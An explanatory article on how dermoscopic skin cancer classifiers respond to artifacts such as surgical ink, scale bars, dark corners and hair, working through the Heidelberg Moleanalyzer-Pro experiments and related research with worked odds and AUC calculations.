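# Skin markings, rulers and dressings as shortcuts in skin cancer image classifiers

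## Skin images, artifacts and what makes one a shortcut

A skin lesion classifier is a program that takes a picture of a mark on the skin and returns a score for how likely the mark is to be cancer. The usual task is to tell a melanoma, a cancer of pigment cells, from a nevus, a benign mole. Most of these programs are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image classifiers that learn from pictures with known diagnoses. Training adjusts the network to reduce the error in its predictions, but doesn't specify which part of the picture to use. If the melanoma pictures contain more pen marks than the mole pictures, responding to pen marks reduces the error, and the finished network may give a harmless mole a high score because a surgeon drew a circle around it.

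Researchers call such pen marks artifacts. The term covers anything visible in the image that is not skin or lesion, or that the camera or lens added, and by convention it includes hair. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data and that the model uses, but that is not a sign of the disease. Many artifacts are not shortcuts, and showing that an artifact changes the model's output is not enough to establish that it is one.

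### Taking the picture

Most of the studies use dermoscopic images, which are photographs of a lesion taken through a lit magnifying lens held on or near the skin. The device is designed to remove glare. According to dermoscopedia's *Principles of Dermoscopy*, the outer layer of skin has a higher refractive index than air, so much of the light reflects off the surface and obscures the light returning from below.

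Dermoscopes remove the glare in two ways. A non-polarised dermoscope has a glass plate that the clinician presses onto the skin over a film of alcohol, gel, water or oil. The liquid's refractive index is close to that of skin, so the surface reflects little light. A polarised dermoscope emits light through one filter and collects it through a second set at right angles to the first. The second filter blocks glare, which keeps its original polarisation, but lets through light that has lost its polarisation by scattering deeper in the skin. Polarised light works without contact or liquid, though devices that switch between the two modes still need contact and liquid.

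A camera or phone attached to the lens records the image. *Dermoscopy practice guidelines for use in telemedicine* (Deda, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) recommends centring the lesion with all its edges visible, including a scale for size, and keeping the same orientation at every visit so that clinicians can compare pictures over time. The guidelines also cite a finding that up to 36% of the dermoscopic images general practitioners took in routine work were of poor quality.

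### From score to call

The classifier outputs a malignancy score between 0 and 1. To turn this score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, often 0.5, and call every lesion that scores above it malignant.

In an invented test set of nine lesions, a classifier gives the four melanomas scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and the five nevi scores of 0.65, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, it classifies three of the four melanomas as malignant, a sensitivity of 75%, and four of the five nevi as benign, a specificity of 80%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the last melanoma and raises sensitivity to 100%, but the nevus at 0.45 is now also classified as malignant, so specificity drops to 60%. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Baldi, Quartulli and colleagues (2010), in *Automated Dermoscopy Image Analysis of Pigmented Skin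 Lesions*, described the disproportionate harm of missed cancers as the main problem of automated diagnosis, which is a reason to set the threshold low and accept some false alarms.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a random malignant lesion scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The nine lesions make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one melanoma and one nevus. The melanomas at 0.90 and 0.70 score higher than all five nevi, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than three. The melanoma therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.85.

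### Where the artifacts come from

Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *DermArtifactDB*, sort dermoscopic artifacts into seven types: ink, ruler markings, patches, dark corners, gel bubbles, gel borders and hair. They count an artifact as present if any part of it is visible, even a single hair or one ruler tick.

Clinicians mark skin with ink, usually to outline a lesion before cutting it out or to find it again at the next visit. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, list red, blue, purple, green and black marks. Since clinicians tend to cut out the lesions that worry them, ink can reflect their opinion of a lesion. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* raises the possibility that, in its own data, which included marked images, surgeons might have outlined the thick, more suspicious-looking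 melanomas.

Clinicians use rulers and other scale bars to record a lesion's size so they can see whether it is growing. Deda and colleagues prefer digital scales, because a physical ruler can sit in the wrong place or cover the skin around the lesion. According to The Practitioner's *CPD frameworks*, most dermatoscopes also have a graticule, a measuring scale built into the instrument. A built-in scale that appears in every picture from one device gives a classifier no information about any particular lesion, but a ruler could, because someone chose to place it beside that lesion.

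Patches are adhesive markers, plasters or dressings placed near a lesion to mark or cover a site. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the large coloured ones that recur in this literature to a study of nevi in children, whose investigators stuck them next to healthy moles. The study's images entered the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which supplies most training images, so a coloured patch in that archive suggests that the lesion is benign. A dressing over a fresh biopsy site might well suggest malignancy.

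Dark corners are the black or shaded edges that the dermoscope's round lens and tube leave in a rectangular photograph. The operator can remove them by zooming in with the camera, not the dermoscope, as *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) points out. Whether a photograph has dark corners can therefore depend on who took it and with what equipment.

Gel bubbles are air trapped in the contact fluid. The operator is supposed to press them out because they restore the boundary between skin and air that the fluid is meant to remove, scattering light and blocking the view of anything under the outer layer of skin. The gel border is the bright ring at the fluid's edge. Hair growing on the skin crosses the lesion and covers its texture and edges.

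Some artifacts also look like features that dermatologists use in diagnosis. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues give their annotators a table of common confusions. Annotators can confuse ink with blue-white veil, a hazy blue area that is a warning sign for melanoma, and gel bubbles with milia-like cysts, small bright dots typical of a harmless growth called seborrheic keratosis. They can also confuse dark hair with ruler lines. If trained people need a table to tell these apart, a network may confuse them too.

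### Why a score moves

Suppose a classifier gives a nevus a score of 0.20, then a score of 0.60 in a second photograph taken after someone drew a blue line beside it. This is a paired-image test, which compares images of the same lesion with and without an artifact so that, as far as possible, nothing else differs. The test shows that the ink changed the output but not why, and there are at least three possible explanations.

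Ink may hide part of the lesion. If a line covers a smooth, regular border, it removes evidence that the mole is benign, both for the network and for a dermatologist looking at the same picture. Hair and bubbles are the most likely to do this because they often lie directly on the lesion. In these cases the error doesn't come from a shortcut the model has learned, so the solution is a better photograph.

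The network may also have seen hardly any ink in training, in which case a bright blue streak can raise or lower its score unpredictably. The score might rise because the network has learned to recognize blue-white veil, a real sign of disease, and mistakes the streak for it. Training on more inked pictures should help, provided they include both melanomas and nevi.

The ink may instead be a shortcut. In that case, it was more common on melanomas in the training set, and the network learned to associate it with "malignant". Adding more inked pictures with the same imbalance would make this worse. A fix, if one exists, has to break the link between ink and diagnosis or stop the network from using it.

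All three explanations are compatible with a rise from 0.20 to 0.60. The best-known ink experiment, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), found that marking raised melanoma scores, but suggests only that an excess of ink among the melanoma training images "may have" caused the rise. Further evidence can narrow the choice. If the score still rises when the artifact is on clear skin, well away from the lesion, hiding is an unlikely explanation. Counting how often the artifact appears with each diagnosis in the training images shows whether there was a link to learn. The most direct check is to train one network on data where ink goes with melanoma and another on data where it goes with nevi. If ink raises the melanoma score in the first network and lowers it in the second, the effect is learned, because neither hiding nor unfamiliarity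 predicts that reversal.

The requirement that a shortcut is "not a sign of the disease" is not always easy to apply. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, note that the skin around a lesion may hold legitimate information; sun damage is an obvious example. Ink is also hard to classify, because it does predict melanoma in a clinic where surgeons mark suspicious lesions. But a classifier that relies on ink is repeating the surgeon's suspicion, so it is no use as a second opinion, and it will make errors when someone marks lesions for another reason.

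### The odds rule

How large a shift should a learned link produce? Bayes' theorem gives a benchmark. Write the score as odds, meaning the score divided by one minus the score, so that 0.20 becomes 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Then:

new odds = old odds × (share of malignant images with the artifact ÷ share of benign images with it)

In a hypothetical training set, 30% of melanoma images and 5% of nevus images contain ink. Ink is therefore 6 times as common in the melanoma images, and a classifier that uses it as independent evidence would multiply the odds of melanoma by 6 when ink is present. A lesion that would score 0.20 for melanoma from its appearance alone has odds of 0.25. Ink raises those odds to 1.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.60.

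Counting images gives the same answer. Suppose 5,000 images show lesions that all look alike, and 1,000 are melanomas and 4,000 are nevi, so each should get a score of 0.20 based on the lesion alone. Ink appears in 300 of the melanoma images and 200 of the nevus images, so 60% of the 500 inked images show melanomas. In that collection, raising the score from 0.20 to 0.60 for inked images is correct. The harm comes when the model is used somewhere ink no longer has the same association with melanoma.

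The rule assumes that ink depends on the diagnosis and on nothing else about the lesion. In practice, surgeons probably mark suspicious-looking lesions, whether or not they are melanomas, and the network can already detect that appearance. Among lesions that look equally suspicious, ink may be nearly as common on nevi as on melanomas, and the correct factor would then be closer to 1. A real network also learns any link imperfectly. The rule therefore gives the direction and rough size of the shift, and a somewhat different measured shift does not refute it.

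The absence of ink is also evidence, though weaker. In the invented set, 70% of melanoma images and 95% of nevus images have no ink, so its absence multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 0.74. A network that had learned the link completely would score clean pictures slightly lower than the lesion alone justifies. In a paired-image test, the odds for the marked picture would then be about eight times those for the clean one (6 / 0.74), rather than six.

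A factor below 1 lowers scores. If 40% of nevus images had a coloured patch and no melanoma image did, the factor would be 0, and the rule would give any lesion beside a patch a score of 0, however malignant it looked. Real networks are less extreme, but lowering scores is more dangerous than raising them because the resulting error is a missed cancer.

Several weak links can also add up. If four artifacts occur independently and each carries a factor of 1.5, their combined factor is about 5. Bissoto and colleagues found only modest correlations between single artifacts and diagnosis, and suggested that networks might combine weak cues in this way. However, they thought it more probable that differences in equipment or procedure too subtle for a person to spot were to blame, and counting rulers or ink marks would not detect those.

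### Shifted scores and scrambled rankings

If someone inked all nine lesions from the earlier example and the network responded exactly as the odds rule predicts, the factor of 6 would apply to every lesion.

| Lesion | Score without ink | Odds | Odds × 6 | Score with ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma A | 0.90 | 9.0 | 54 | 0.98 |
| Melanoma B | 0.70 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.93 |
| Melanoma C | 0.60 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
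| Melanoma D | 0.40 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Nevus E | 0.65 | 1.9 | 11 | 0.92 |
| Nevus F | 0.45 | 0.82 | 4.9 | 0.83 |
| Nevus G | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Nevus H | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Nevus I | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

At the old threshold of 0.5, sensitivity rises from 75% to 100% and specificity falls from 80% to 40%. Anyone reading only the sensitivity would think the ink had improved the classifier. The AUC stays at 0.85 because all the scores rose but the order of the lesions did not change. Raising the threshold to about 0.86 would restore all nine original classifications.

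That repair works only because every lesion has ink on it. If only nevus F has ink, its score of 0.83 is higher than those of three of the four melanomas, the AUC drops to 0.75, and no new threshold restores the original calls. If only melanoma D has ink, the AUC rises to 0.95. The network responds to ink in the same way in all three cases, so the different results come from which lesions have it.

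Ordinary testing can miss a shortcut. If the test images come from the same collection as the training images, ink appears mostly with melanomas in both, and the shortcut raises the AUC. Bissoto and colleagues point out that a biased model will outscore an unbiased one on such a test, but that a lower score alone doesn't show that a model is unbiased, since any bad model also scores low. They proposed the trap set, a train and test split that reverses the link between artifact and diagnosis at test time, so that a model relying on the artifact does badly.

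In a paired-image test where every lesion gets the mark, the AUC does not change if all scores shift by the same amount. If the AUC falls, the mark moved some scores more than others, perhaps because it covered more of one lesion or because the network's response depends on the rest of the image. The 2019 ink experiment shows both uniform and uneven shifts. Specificity fell by nearly half while the AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, so most of the lost specificity came from nevus and melanoma scores rising together.

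## Surgical ink added to the same lesions

From August to November 2018, dermatologists at Heidelberg University tested a commercial classifier on three versions of images of the same 130 lesions (107 nevi and 23 melanomas): with clean skin around the lesion, with violet surgical ink beside it, and with the ink cropped out. Winkler, Fink and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Dermatology* as "Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance". The classifier, Moleanalyzer-Pro, was a CNN sold in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

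### Real ink on nevi, digital ink on melanomas

For the nevi, the team drew on the patient's skin with gentian violet, the dye in many surgical markers, and took a second photograph. For the melanomas, they added the ink digitally to the existing photograph, probably because surgeons remove a melanoma soon after finding it, while a harmless mole can be left in place and photographed again.

This creates a possible confound, because all of the nevi but none of the melanomas were photographed a second time. The second photograph may differ in more than the ink if the operator presses harder, tilts the lens or uses more fluid. The team therefore marked 20 of the nevi both ways and found that real and digital ink gave similar scores. Digital ink leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, so rephotographing the nevi is unlikely to have caused the change in scores.

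Twenty nevi are too few to rule out a small difference between the two versions. If that difference typically varied by 0.2 from one nevus to the next, an average difference of up to about 0.09 could go unnoticed. But the mean nevus score rose by 0.38 with ink, so a difference of 0.09 would explain only a small part of the rise.

### Seventeen false alarms became 58

| | Unmarked | Marked | Cropped |
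|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| False alarms among 107 nevi | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Missed melanomas among 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |
| Mean nevus score | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Ink added a net 41 false alarms. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the 95% confidence intervals for specificity were far apart, at 76.0% to 89.8% without ink and 36.7% to 55.2% with it. But the improvement in sensitivity came from a single melanoma that the classifier missed in the clean picture and caught in the marked one.

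Clinicians need to know how many alarms are real. In the clean pictures, 22 of the 39 lesions that the classifier called malignant were melanomas (56%), compared with 23 of 81 in the marked pictures (28%). Melanomas are also much rarer in ordinary practice than in this set, where they made up 18% of the lesions. Among 1,000 lesions with only 10 melanomas, the classifier would raise about 157 false alarms without ink and 537 with it, if its specificities stayed the same.

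The AUC fell much less. The set's 107 nevi and 23 melanomas form 2,461 pairs of one nevus and one melanoma. The classifier scored the nevus as more likely to be melanoma in about 76 of these pairs (3%) without ink and about 192 (8%) with it.

Ink raised the mean nevus score from about 0.16 to about 0.54, and the counts suggest that this came from large increases for some nevi rather than a moderate increase for all of them. In all three versions, the mean score almost exactly equals the share of nevi that were false alarms: 17 of 107 (0.16), 58 of 107 (0.54) and 3 of 107 (0.03). The simplest explanation is that nearly every nevus scored close to 0 or close to 1. If so, ink moved roughly four in ten nevi almost the whole length of the scale and barely changed most of the others. One nevus, for example, went from 0.001 to 0.981.

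### Heat maps

Winkler and colleagues also made heat maps, which colour each pixel by how much the network's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. After the network scores an image, a backward pass calculates these changes. The maps suggested that the blue ink lines caused the extra false alarms.

The melanoma scores of some nevi hardly changed when there was ink beside them. Since the network was the same, its response to ink must also depend on the lesion or on the look of the particular mark.

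Heat maps are weak evidence of what changed a score. They measure the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, whereas drawing a line changes thousands of pixels by a large amount at once. They also work poorly near the ends of the scale, because a network that scores a nevus at 0.001 will barely respond to a small change anywhere in the picture. Software usually rescales each map so that its strongest pixel is brightest, so a nevus whose score depends on ink and one whose score doesn't can produce equally vivid maps. The paired scores establish that ink changed the output, and the maps support the idea that the network responded to the ink itself rather than to some accidental difference between the photographs.

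### Did melanomas carry more ink in training?

Winkler and colleagues' proposed explanation was that the melanoma training images contained an excess of ink. They couldn't check this because the commercial images were not open to inspection, so they counted ink in the public ISIC archive instead and found it on 2.4% of melanomas and 2.3% of nevi.

Those figures are nearly equal, so the ratio in the odds rule is 2.4 ÷ 2.3, or about 1.04. If a network had learned this link perfectly, adding ink would move a nevus's score from 0.20 to 0.21, and a score of 0.001 would stay at 0.001. The odds for the nevus that went to 0.981 instead rose from about 0.001 to about 52, a factor of roughly 50,000.

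To justify a factor like that, ink would have to be far more common on melanomas than on nevi in the training set. If 30% of the melanomas had ink, no more than about one nevus in 170,000 could have it, and the product was trained on little more than 120,000 images of all kinds. The explanation therefore requires a commercial set with practically no inked nevi. That could happen if the melanomas came from surgical patients and the nevi from routine mole checks, where nobody had a reason to draw on the skin. But if the commercial images resembled ISIC, every 50,000 nevi would include more than 1,000 with ink, and a network that treated ink as near-proof of melanoma would have misclassified most of them in training.

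Two other things could shrink the factor. The first is that a network's score may not be a good probability. Before its final step, a network adds up evidence as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and many networks produce totals that are too extreme. If this network's log-odds were twice as large as the evidence justified, the true factor would be the square root of 50,000, or about 220. If they were three times as large, it would be the cube root, or about 37. Both are still far above 1.04, but a factor of 37 would require a much less unusual training set than a factor of 50,000.

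The second is that the ISIC count combines all ink. Clinicians use several colours, and the similar totals of 2.4% and 2.3% could hide a strong link between diagnosis and one colour or style of mark. If surgeons tended to outline melanomas in violet while other clinicians put black dots next to moles, the totals could match even though violet ink predicted melanoma. Wegley and colleagues manually counted 621 inked images among the 25,331 in ISIC 2019, or 2.5%. This supports the view that ink is rare in ISIC, but they did not split the count by diagnosis, so it cannot show whether such a link exists.

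Ink can be far more common in other image sets. *Global Saliency* (2019) describes 12,563 clinical photographs, taken without a dermoscope, in which ink, where present, marked the biopsy site. Ink appeared on 58% of the melanomas and 48% of the nevi, a mild link. Melanomas were 1.2 times as likely as nevi to be marked, and nevi were about 1.2 times as likely as melanomas to be unmarked. Together, these ratios mean that adding ink to a clean picture should multiply the classifier's odds of melanoma by about 1.5, enough to raise a nevus's score from 0.20 to 0.27. A mild link is expected when every lesion was biopsied, since clinicians marked suspicious moles as well as cancers.

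### What the network was probably doing with the ink

The public counts do not support the idea that the network had learned an ordinary imbalance in ink, and the size of the shift is evidence against a mild one. The remaining explanations are an extreme imbalance in the private training images or some other mechanism.

The easiest explanation to rule out is that the ink hid important parts of the moles. Cropping the pictures to the lesion would not have uncovered those parts, yet the cropped pictures gave the best results of the three sets. The ink must have been mostly on the surrounding skin.

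The violet ink seems to have pushed scores specifically towards melanoma, rather than changing them at random because it was unfamiliar. Random changes would also raise the scores of nevi, which start near 0, but they should lower the scores of melanomas, which start near 1. Ink turned at least 41 of the 90 correctly classified nevi into false alarms. At the same rate, about 10 of the 22 correctly classified melanomas should have dropped below the threshold, but none did. The comparison is rough, since the melanomas may have started further from the threshold and their ink was digital.

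The experiment can't distinguish between the two remaining explanations. The network may have learned to associate surgical ink with melanoma because its training images included very few inked nevi. Or it may have mistaken a blue-violet streak for blue-white veil, in which case ink would not be a shortcut under the definition used here.

Researchers without access to the training images could partly test the two explanations by drawing on the same nevi in green or black. If those colours raised the scores as much as violet, the veil explanation would be less plausible. If only violet raised them, both explanations would remain possible, because the network might have seen only violet ink in training.

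Of the 107 marked nevi, 49 were still classified as benign. If the ink had multiplied every lesion's odds by 50,000, as the odds rule assumes, any nevus with a starting score above about 0.00002 would have crossed the 0.5 threshold. So either those 49 nevi started with scores below that, which is possible for a network that produces extreme scores, or the effect of the ink varied with the rest of the image. The second seems more likely to me, given how CNNs combine features, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

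### Why cropping beat the clean photographs

The classifier did better on pictures with the ink cropped out than on the clean, uncropped pictures, which suggests that ink was not the only problem. False alarms fell from 17 to 3, and wrongly ordered pairs fell from about 76 to about 17. The confidence intervals for specificity don't overlap (76.0% to 89.8% against 92.1% to 99.0%), so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

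Cropping changes several things at once, and any of them could have helped:

- It removes whatever else was around the lesion, such as hair, bubbles, dark corners or a second mole. Some of the 17 original false alarms may have come from these.
- It enlarges the lesion. CNNs usually shrink every picture to a fixed size first, so a mole that fills the frame keeps more of its detail than one in the middle of a wide view.
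- It may make the picture more like the training images, if those were mostly close views.
- It adds human judgement. An expert decided where each lesion ended, and that decision is a piece of diagnostic work that the classifier would otherwise have had to do.

The study had no fourth set containing clean pictures cropped in the same way, so the drop from 58 false alarms to 3 combines the effect of removing ink with any other effects of cropping. With that set, if cropped clean pictures and cropped marked pictures scored alike, cropping would have removed the effect of ink completely, and the gap between cropped and uncropped clean pictures would measure the other effects of cropping. Later studies of automatic cropping have to deal with the same problem.

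### How far the result reaches

Nobody had confirmed the nevi by histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, so their benign label rests on clinical judgement. A few could have been early melanomas, in which case some of the apparent false alarms were correct. This affects the absolute specificities more than the comparison between versions. A mislabelled nevus has the same label in all three versions, so mislabelling can't explain why 41 more nevi crossed the threshold after someone drew on the skin.

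The small number of melanomas is a bigger weakness. There are only 23, so each one accounts for more than 4 percentage points of sensitivity, and detecting all of them is still compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 85.7%. The study can't rule out that ink sometimes lowers a melanoma's score, which would be a more dangerous error than raising a benign lesion's score.

The patients had fair skin, so the results may not carry over to darker skin, where violet ink stands out less and the classifier may behave differently even on unmarked images. Experts cropped the images by hand, so 97.2% is a poor estimate of what a busy clinic or an automatic tool would achieve. The experiment also tested only the 2018 version of one product, and a retrained version could respond to ink more, less or not at all.

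Some of the researchers had ties to the maker of Moleanalyzer-Pro. Those ties are unlikely to have inflated the main finding, since it was bad for the product. They are more relevant to the accompanying advice that clinicians avoid skin markings in images meant for a CNN, because following it requires a change from users and not from the manufacturer.

### Responses and a partial replication

JAMA Dermatology ran an editorial alongside the study, and no formal rebuttal seems to have followed. Later researchers mostly accepted the finding and argued about how to respond. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, considered it highly unrealistic to expect every dermatologist to stop marking lesions, and thought that stopping might even make dermatologists worse at their work. They also objected to cropping images by hand because it takes an experienced dermatologist's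 time. Photographing lesions before marking them would avoid both objections for new images, but would not help with those already in archives.

*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cited the ink result but kept its marked images. The reasoning was that ink had caused false alarms on benign nevi, whereas this data set contained only melanomas, all of which needed excision. That rules out the error found in Heidelberg, but not a possible link between ink and thick melanomas.

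The Heidelberg group later tested the same product with scale bars. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei came closest to independently replicating the ink experiment. They obtained the clean and marked images of the same 130 lesions and scored them with their own network. They couldn't reproduce the original bias directly because the product's model and training data were proprietary, so they deliberately trained their network to be biased. They started with 35,574 ISIC images, deleted every benign image with ink, copied the inked malignant images 20 times with small random alterations, and trained a standard CNN on the result.

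Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained the classifier six times from different random starting points. Its average AUC was 0.990 on the clean pictures and 0.902 on the marked ones. Heat maps made with the same gradient method seemed to show less emphasis on the lesion when ink was present, and possibly more on the ink, although they warned that the method is simple and has known faults.

This shows that a one-sided link between ink and malignancy is enough to make a network perform worse on these same images. It is much weaker evidence that such a link affected Moleanalyzer-Pro. The researchers chose the amount of skew to produce a bias similar to the one in the original study, so the similar drop in AUC is not independent confirmation.

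The errors don't match very well either. At a threshold of 0.5, the skewed network's accuracy, the share of all lesions it classified correctly, fell from 90.3% to 85.3%. The product's accuracy, calculated from its sensitivity and specificity, fell from 86% to 55%. An accuracy of 85.3% means about 19 errors in 130 lesions, so the skewed network produced at most about 19 false alarms, a third of the product's 58. The skewed network's ranking of the lesions worsened more than the product's, even though its accuracy fell less.

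Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei did not report how a network trained on the unskewed ISIC images handled the marked pictures, which would have directly tested the 2019 explanation. Ink appears on 2.4% of melanomas and 2.3% of nevi in those images, so under the odds rule the network's scores should hardly change when ink is added. A large rise would have suggested that the network was confusing ink with blue-white veil, or making some other mistake unrelated to how often surgeons mark melanomas.

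## Scale bars, dark corners, hair and gel bubbles added to the same lesions

The Heidelberg group ran two more tests of Moleanalyzer-Pro, one with scale bars and one with dark corners. In both, the researchers edited image files rather than drawing on the patient, so every version of a lesion came from the same photograph. This avoids a problem in the ink study, where a second photograph of a nevus might have differed in more than the ink.

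### Six scale bars on 130 lesions

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, added each of six scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions (107 nevi and 23 melanomas), making 910 images including the originals. On the images without scale bars, the classifier detected 20 of the 23 melanomas (87.0%) and correctly classified 94 of the 107 nevi as benign (87.9%), with an AUC of 0.953.

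Four of the six bars significantly lowered specificity (p < 0.001 for each). The abstract describes a "decrease" with a "range 0%-43.9%". These must be the specificities with the bars in place, because a decrease of zero could not be statistically significant. So each of these four bars caused at least 60 false alarms, compared with 13 on the clean pictures and 58 in the ink study. With the worst bar, the classifier called all 107 nevi malignant.

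The classifier caught between 20 and 22 of the 23 melanomas whichever scale bar was present. With the worst bar, it missed at least one melanoma and called every nevus malignant, so it did worse than if it had called every lesion malignant.

That combination also means that the worst bar changed the order of the lesions. At least one melanoma must have scored below all 107 nevi, which can't have happened on the clean pictures. Their AUC of 0.953 means that about 116 of the 2,461 melanoma-nevus pairs were in the wrong order. A melanoma below every nevus would account for 107 of those pairs. The other two missed melanomas each scored below at least the 13 nevi that raised false alarms, which would add at least 26 more, for a total of at least 133. The odds rule doesn't change the order of the lesions, so it can't describe what this bar did.

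Two of the six bars significantly lowered the AUC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520. An AUC of 0.520 is little better than chance and means about 1,180 wrongly ordered pairs. Four bars lowered specificity, so at least two of them produced 60 or more false alarms without significantly lowering the AUC.

The lesions are probably those of the ink study, since the counts of nevi and melanomas match exactly. On the clean images, the classifier missed one melanoma and raised 17 false alarms in the ink study, but missed three and raised 13 here. A newer version of the network would explain this difference, and Winkler and colleagues describe more than 150,000 training images, compared with more than 120,000 in the ink study. If the lesions are the same, the two studies show that two different artifacts raise scores on one set of moles rather than on two independent samples of patients, and the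 evidence on melanomas still comes from 23 lesions.

### Why would a scale bar look like cancer?

*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) reports that earlier work had linked ruler marks with benign lesions and the black frames of dark corners with malignant ones. A network that had learned the ruler link from an imbalance like the one in public collections would give lower malignancy scores when a scale bar appeared, but Moleanalyzer-Pro gave higher ones.

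The private training set may have had a different imbalance. A built-in scale doesn't help predict the diagnosis within one device's pictures, but a training set pools pictures from many devices. If a skin cancer clinic contributed most of the pictures with one style of bar, that bar would predict melanoma in the pooled set. This would also explain why only some bars did harm, although unfamiliar-looking bars could produce the same pattern.

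Someone without access to the training images could help decide between these explanations by overlaying a shape that no manufacturer uses. If the shape raised scores as much as the harmful bars did, a learned link with a particular manufacturer would not be needed to explain the increase.

Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of images meant for the network unless something counteracts their effect. This conflicts with the advice of Deda and colleagues to include a scale. Software can satisfy both by storing the photograph without the bar and drawing the bar only when a person views it. With a physical ruler on the skin, the clinician would have to take a second photograph without it.

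### Dark corners of three sizes

Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, started with 233 lesions (60 malignant, 173 benign) photographed without dark corners. They made three altered copies of each picture, with small, medium and large dark corners, and submitted all 932 images to the same product.

Small and medium dark corners made little difference. Large ones significantly raised the malignancy scores. With them, the classifier called 21 benign lesions malignant instead of 6, and specificity fell from 96.5% to 87.9%. It also detected 58 of the 60 malignant lesions instead of 54, though a difference of four lesions could be due to chance. At these specificities, among 1,000 lesions of which 10 were malignant, the classifier would raise about 34 false alarms without dark corners and 120 with large ones.

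Dark corners were compared at three sizes, which the ink study did not do for its markings. Many dermoscopes leave some dark edge, so ordinary training pictures probably include many small corners around both benign and malignant lesions. Large corners may be rarer, or more common around malignant lesions. They also cover more of the surrounding skin, and perhaps the edge of a big lesion, so hiding part of the image is a more plausible explanation for their effect than it was for ink drawn beside a mole.

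### Lost ranking and shifted scores

The table compares results on clean pictures with the lowest figures for any scale bar and with the figures for large dark corners. The lowest specificity and the lowest AUC may come from different scale bars.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scale bar | 87.0% | 87.9% | 13 of 107 | 0.953 |
| Lowest with any scale bar | 87.0% | 0% | 107 of 107 | 0.520 |
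| No dark corners | 90.0% | 96.5% | 6 of 173 | 0.961 |
| Large dark corners | 96.7% | 87.9% | 21 of 173 | 0.962 |

Large dark corners had almost the same effect as lowering the threshold. The classifier called more lesions malignant, both benign and malignant ones, but it separated the two as well as before. A clinic whose pictures all had large corners could raise the threshold and recover roughly the original balance of errors. The AUC is a total over 10,380 pairs, so some lesions may have changed places in the ranking, but any such swaps cancelled out.

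Changing the threshold cannot fix an AUC of 0.520, because the scores no longer do much to separate melanomas from other lesions. The clinic would need a picture without the bar. Other bars lowered specificity but not the AUC. They seem to have shifted the scores as dark corners did, but by much more. With only 23 melanomas, however, the test could have missed a moderate decline in how well the scores ranked the lesions.

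As in the nine-lesion example, resetting the threshold for dark corners works only if every picture has them. A clinic with two dermoscopes, one that leaves large dark corners and one that leaves none, would need a separate threshold for each device.

### Frames and rulers in research networks

Researchers without access to a commercial product's training images have run similar tests on networks they trained themselves. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) compared the outputs for the same picture with and without black frames, ruler marks and red circles. The researchers inserted these artifacts because removing them from real pictures is very complicated. They added the same frame to every picture but varied the size, angle and position of the rulers.

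The red circles served as a comparison because none of the three collections in the study contained them, so a network could not have learned to associate them with a diagnosis. If a circle changed the scores as much as a ruler did, unfamiliarity might explain both effects. The comparison is imperfect because some of the randomly placed circles fell on the lesion and could have hidden part of it.

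*The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) extended the test to 25 artifacts, five each of frames, rulers, regular hair, short hair and dense hair. The researchers counted how many predictions switched when they added each artifact. Thin frames usually switched predictions from malignant to benign, and large frames switched them from benign to malignant.

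Covered skin doesn't easily explain this reversal. A thin frame covers less of the picture than a large one, so if that were the cause, the thin frame should have a weaker effect in the same direction. The network seems to have responded to the two frames as different features.

Rulers usually switched predictions from malignant to benign, the opposite of what scale bars did to Moleanalyzer-Pro. This error is more dangerous because it misses cancers. The training data could also change the direction. When the researchers added synthetic images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, to the training data, a thin ruler at the bottom of the picture switched predictions from benign to malignant. The ruler's pixels were the same, so the change can't be explained by the ruler hiding part of the image. Together with the Moleanalyzer-Pro results, this means that knowing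 an image contains a ruler isn't enough to predict which way a given classifier will err.

*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* measured how much frames harmed three types of network, using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of malignant calls that are correct. Inserting a frame lowered F1 by 12.7 points in EfficientNet, a CNN, and by 56.62 points in ViT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Almost all the benign predictions switched to malignant. Inserting a ruler did less damage than inserting a frame.

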